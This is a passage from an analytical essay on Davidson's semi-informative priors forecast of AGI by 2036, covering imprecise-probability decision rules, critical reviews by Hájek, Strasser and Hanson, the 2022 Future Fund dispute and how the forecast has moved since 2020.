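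MWER also fails to explain a pattern that has led many people to favour sets of probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both preferences favour known odds, and no single probability measure can produce them together. MWER cannot produce them either if the bets are offered in separate pairs. Regret depends only on differences between payoffs in the same state, and a yellow marble pays the same on both bets in each pair. So whatever the weights, someone who prefers red to blue under MWER must also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow".

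Halpern's comparison of a fair coin with one of unknown bias has a similar problem. Suppose that every possible bias has full weight and the only choice is which coin to bet on for heads. MWER then ranks the two bets equally, as expected utility would. If bets on tails are also available, it ranks bets on the fair coin higher. Halpern's rule therefore reflects the difference in confidence only for some sets of options.

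In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) found that three other recent rules had difficulty justifying a preference for known odds across a series of choices. He concluded that no adequate rule had yet been found.

The dispute has practical consequences. An Effective Altruism Forum post that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses the paper to dismiss an argument from unawareness that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another. MWER would also avoid that conclusion, because it ranks every pair of available actions.

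### Tests of performance

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis also compared the two approaches by simulation in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. They ran a betting contest over 1,000 games with a coin of unknown bias. Before each game the players saw four more tosses, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained, at odds that varied randomly. One player started from Laplace's assumption that every bias was equally likely and maximised expected winnings. The others used sets of measures, with nine different decision rules.

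None of those nine rules beat the player with a single measure. Some matched that player when the coin was fair or moderately biased, but all did worse when the bias was strong. The sets adjusted too slowly, so the players using them bet wrongly or abstained when they could have won. Narrower sets would have performed better but represented the initial ignorance less faithfully. Radzvilas and colleagues call this tradeoff the ambiguity dilemma.

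The players with sets updated each measure separately, so the contest did not test Halpern and Leung's weights. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to theirs, which discards any measure that gave the evidence less than a fixed fraction of the highest probability that any measure gave it. With the fraction set at three quarters, this method did no better than ordinary sets, and a single toss of heads ruled out a fair coin. Under Halpern and Leung's weights, after one head, the fair coin would still have half the weight of a coin that always lands heads.

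A method based on confidence intervals did match the single-measure player, but without special precautions it can lead someone to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Peden and colleagues concluded that no theory studied so far represents ignorance better than a single measure without sacrificing some performance, consistency, or both.

These results count against using sets of probabilities when evidence arrives quickly, as with coin tosses. Evidence about AGI arrives slowly, so a forecaster who replaced Halpern's set with a single probability measure could not expect the same advantage.

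## The other reviewers' verdicts and the forecast since 2021

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser shared Halpern's discomfort with a single number, while Robin Hanson doubted that such a simple model was reliable for the next few decades. In 2022, commenters on *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) were still arguing about how damaging these reviews were. One of them, Greg Colbourn, observed that the reviewers had criticised the model without giving different answers.

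### Hájek and Strasser on precision

Hájek and Strasser reviewed a version with a final probability of 7.3%. They called this "a nice summary of his conclusion", but thought that the decimal place hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices Davidson had made, and they wanted a wider range. They added that one might go further and agree with the philosopher James Joyce that the evidence permits no precise probability.

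Hájek and Strasser distinguished this further position from saying that several precise probabilities are reasonable. If any precise figure from 1% to 18% is reasonable for AGI by 2036, one reader may settle on 3% and another on 15%. Asked whether AGI by 2036 is more likely than drawing an ace from a shuffled pack, which has a probability of 7.7%, the first would say no and the second yes. On the view Hájek and Strasser attributed to Joyce, a single reader holds the whole range at once. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes the usual model of such a state, citing earlier work by Hájek among others. A set of probability functions represents the person's beliefs, and a comparison definitely holds only if it holds for every function in the set. Someone whose set runs from 1% to 18% definitely thinks AGI by 2036 is less likely than heads on a fair coin, but there is no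 definite answer to whether they think it more likely than drawing an ace.

Davidson presented his published range in the first way, as the result of other inputs that he found plausible, and he expected different people to reach different figures. He also gave his headline figure as "about 8%", which deals with the decimal place but does not answer the larger objection. Halpern's weighted sets are closer to the second view, although he cared mainly about how to choose an action from such a set.

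Hájek and Strasser also objected to treating AI research as a series of Bernoulli trials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide later argued, more harshly, that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone give it a probability, so the resulting forecast is useless. Davidson's report contains an answer to this objection. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance that AGI takes no more than 300 years of effort, so anyone who dislikes the idea of trials can start from the 300 years instead. They would still need a reason to choose 300 over 100 or 1,000, and Davidson had only his reference classes and judgement to support his choice.

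The two philosophers also contributed to the framework. Davidson credits them with the link between reference classes and the number of virtual successes.

### Hanson on the early years

Hanson began *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* by complaining about the report's presentation. He wrote that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while lesser papers scatter them and make readers search for them. The published summary has a table of the main inputs, but readers have to go to an appendix to learn that the low estimate uses half a virtual success instead of one, or that the central estimate divides its 30% weight on compute among three rules, with 5%, 10% and 15%.

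Hanson's main objection concerned the shape of the forecast. Davidson's basic curve is highest in the first year of research and falls from then on, but Hanson suspected that the true distribution might be a lump, low at first and then rising to a peak. If so, he argued, the model's errors would probably be worst for the earliest dates, where the two shapes differ most. He was more comfortable using such a model to estimate a median date. But Open Philanthropy wanted estimates for the early end of the distribution, such as the 8% chance by 2036, and had little use for the median. Under the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median date is 2383, given the failures up to 2020.

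A calculation that is neither Hanson's nor Davidson's gives an idea of how large the error could be. The table compares the probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, under Davidson's calendar-year rule and under log-normal curves, which rise to a peak and then have a long tail. All the curves in a row have the same median, counted from 1956. There is a 95% chance that the true time is within a factor of about seven of the median under the wide curve, and within a factor of 2.7 under the narrow one.

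| Median time to AGI | Davidson's rule | Wide lump | Narrow lump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 100 years | 8.9% | 12.5% | 17% |

The forecast stays within the factor of two that Davidson claimed for any reasonable distribution if the lump is wide, but falls to less than a tenth of his figure if the lump is narrow and has a median of 300 years. Hanson's objection is therefore serious only for a forecaster who has a fairly definite idea of how long AGI will take.

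Davidson's report allows for part of this. He thought his framework was unsuitable for anyone confident that AGI would arrive by some end date, and recommended that they use a normal or uniform distribution instead. He also listed eleven families of distribution, including the log-normal, that he believed his framework could not approximate, though he had inspected them only very quickly. A researcher who follows the field might have a basis for a narrow curve that Davidson's isolated observer mostly lacks.

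### How Karnofsky and Beckstead used the report

Holden Karnofsky, whose earlier forecast had supplied the target year of 2036, used Davidson's report in his case for taking AI seriously. He argued that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could well arrive this century. Karnofsky wrote in the Cold Takes post *Where AI forecasting stands today* that the Open Philanthropy reports he relied on had received significant outside review, and that academics working on uncertainty and probability had reviewed Davidson's. He acknowledged "significant points of disagreement" but did not think any of the reports contradicted a clear consensus among experts or in the literature.

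Checking whether this report contradicts an expert consensus is a weak test, because there is no consensus on whether a single probability can represent deep uncertainty. A reviewer could reject Davidson's approach entirely without showing any such contradiction. Karnofsky wrote that no robust expert consensus supported claims such as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

Davidson's report was one of nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary of the evidence. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, only three of the nine gave a quantitative forecast of the date. The other two were Ajeya Cotra's estimate based on computation and a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. The critique found that Karnofsky had read the numbers accurately. But six of the nine pieces came from Open Philanthropy, and the critique includes a request that Karnofsky explain how much weight each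 had received. Without that explanation, nobody can tell how much his forecast would have changed if he had accepted Halpern's or Hanson's objections.

Nick Beckstead used the report more directly. Davidson thanks him in the acknowledgements for prompting the investigation. By September 2022 Beckstead was at the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views on AI. Beckstead and his colleagues invited challenges to Beckstead's own forecasts of a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Among his reasons for these forecasts, Beckstead cited the family of distributions that Davidson had used, called Davidson's version of the approach the best, and quoted the 8% figure.

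Beckstead's 60% by 2100 is three times Davidson's central figure for the same date. He reached it by adding considerations that Davidson had set aside, including continued progress in hardware and algorithms and his own impression of recent results in deep learning. Davidson meant readers to use the report as a starting point in this way. Halpern had declined to bet on Davidson's conclusions at all, but Beckstead defined his probabilities as fair betting odds, at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against.

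### The 2022 dispute over the reviews

On 26 September 2022, three days after the announcement, a commenter called nostalgebraist said that more experts might enter if the Future Fund explained why the existing reviews had not changed its mind. The commenter judged that all three reviews of Davidson's report "made strong negative assessments", meaning that someone who agreed with any of the reviews would not use the report's reasoning to make decisions in the way Karnofsky and Beckstead recommended.

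Davidson answered two days later. He pointed out that he had published a response to each review, and he disputed the description of two of them, Halpern's and the philosophers'. He wrote that the reviewers had objected in the quoted passages that the numbers were too precise or that one probability measure was not enough. He added that they had not called the estimate too high or too low, or said that people should worry more or less about AI. He also quoted Halpern's praise for the report.

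Nostalgebraist judged a review by what it implied for someone using the report to make decisions, while Davidson judged it by whether the reviewer thought the estimate was wrong. By the first test, nostalgebraist was right about Halpern, who objected to basing decisions on a single averaged probability. But "strong negative" goes too far as a description of the whole review, since Halpern found the estimate as reasonable as any other single figure.

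The description fits Hájek and Strasser least well. Beckstead used priors of this kind mainly to argue that the chance of AGI within twenty years was not trivial. A wider range would undermine that argument only if the range extended almost to zero, and the two philosophers did not say in their passage where it should end.

It fits Hanson best. He especially distrusted the model for early dates, which were the dates Karnofsky and Beckstead cited it for. Davidson's comment did not dispute nostalgebraist's account of Hanson's review.

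The contest did not settle the matter. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would probably never be paid. It is also unclear whether the forecast had much practical effect. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had some knowledge of Open Philanthropy doubted that its published timelines had much affected its grants for technical research. The commenter also recalled that Davidson's report implied significantly later dates than Cotra's, while his subsequent work on takeoff speeds implied significantly earlier ones. Davidson's own forecasts therefore differed widely depending on the method.

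### What has happened since 2020

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and the years since 2020 provide little evidence about it. The calendar-year rule with Davidson's central inputs gave a 363/368, or 98.6%, chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025. A forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, spread evenly over the sixteen years, would have given an 84% chance of the same outcome. Five years without AGI therefore favour Davidson's rule over this much bolder forecast by odds of less than 1.2 to 1.

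By the end of 2025, the rule's probability for 2036 had fallen from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%, where 11 is the number of years left. Almost all of the fall comes from the approaching deadline, since the rule still gives 4.2% (16/384) for the sixteen years starting in 2026. Davidson's weighted central estimate for 2036 has also fallen, to 4.6%. He calculated that figure in advance for anyone who ruled out AGI by 2025, using the growth rates he assumed in 2021 for research and compute.

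Davidson's assumption about spending now looks much too low. Following Cotra's tentative forecasts, he assumed that the computation for the largest AI system would cost $1 billion by 2036 and that spending would then stay constant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training already cost about $1 billion. For his high estimate, Davidson had assumed $100 billion by 2036.

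Higher spending raises the forecast less than one might expect, because the model counts percentage increases in compute. A hundredfold increase in spending adds only as many trials as the hundredfold fall in compute prices that Davidson had already assumed. For example, his rule based on animal evolution starts counting at 10^21 operations and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41. If AGI has not arrived by 10^28 operations, the rule gives a 2/29 chance, or about 7%, that it arrives by 10^30. This rule had only 15% of the initial weight in the central estimate. Early spending also gives AI more chances to succeed by a given date, but if AGI does not follow, the model records more failures and lowers its forecast.

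Davidson's figures are hard to compare with forecasts made on the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. For example, a survey might ask experts when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives by 2100, and get a median answer of 2050.

That date seems far earlier than Davidson's forecast because he gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. Under the same assumption that AGI does arrive by 2100, his central forecast implies a 40% chance (8/20) that it arrives before the end of 2036, and the median probably falls in the 2040s. The two forecasts would therefore be close on timing under that assumption, but the survey's median would not indicate how likely AGI is by 2100.

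The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, existing models can complete half the time. The tasks are largely in software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. It has grown faster since then. The time horizon is not a probability of AGI, and long software tasks are a small part of what Davidson's definition requires.

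Davidson's isolated observer would not know about METR's results. Under the calendar-year rule, 2025 counted as one more failure, just as 1957 had. In 2021 Davidson expected evidence about actual systems to lower his near-term figures, but by late 2026 the same kind of evidence is a reason to raise them.
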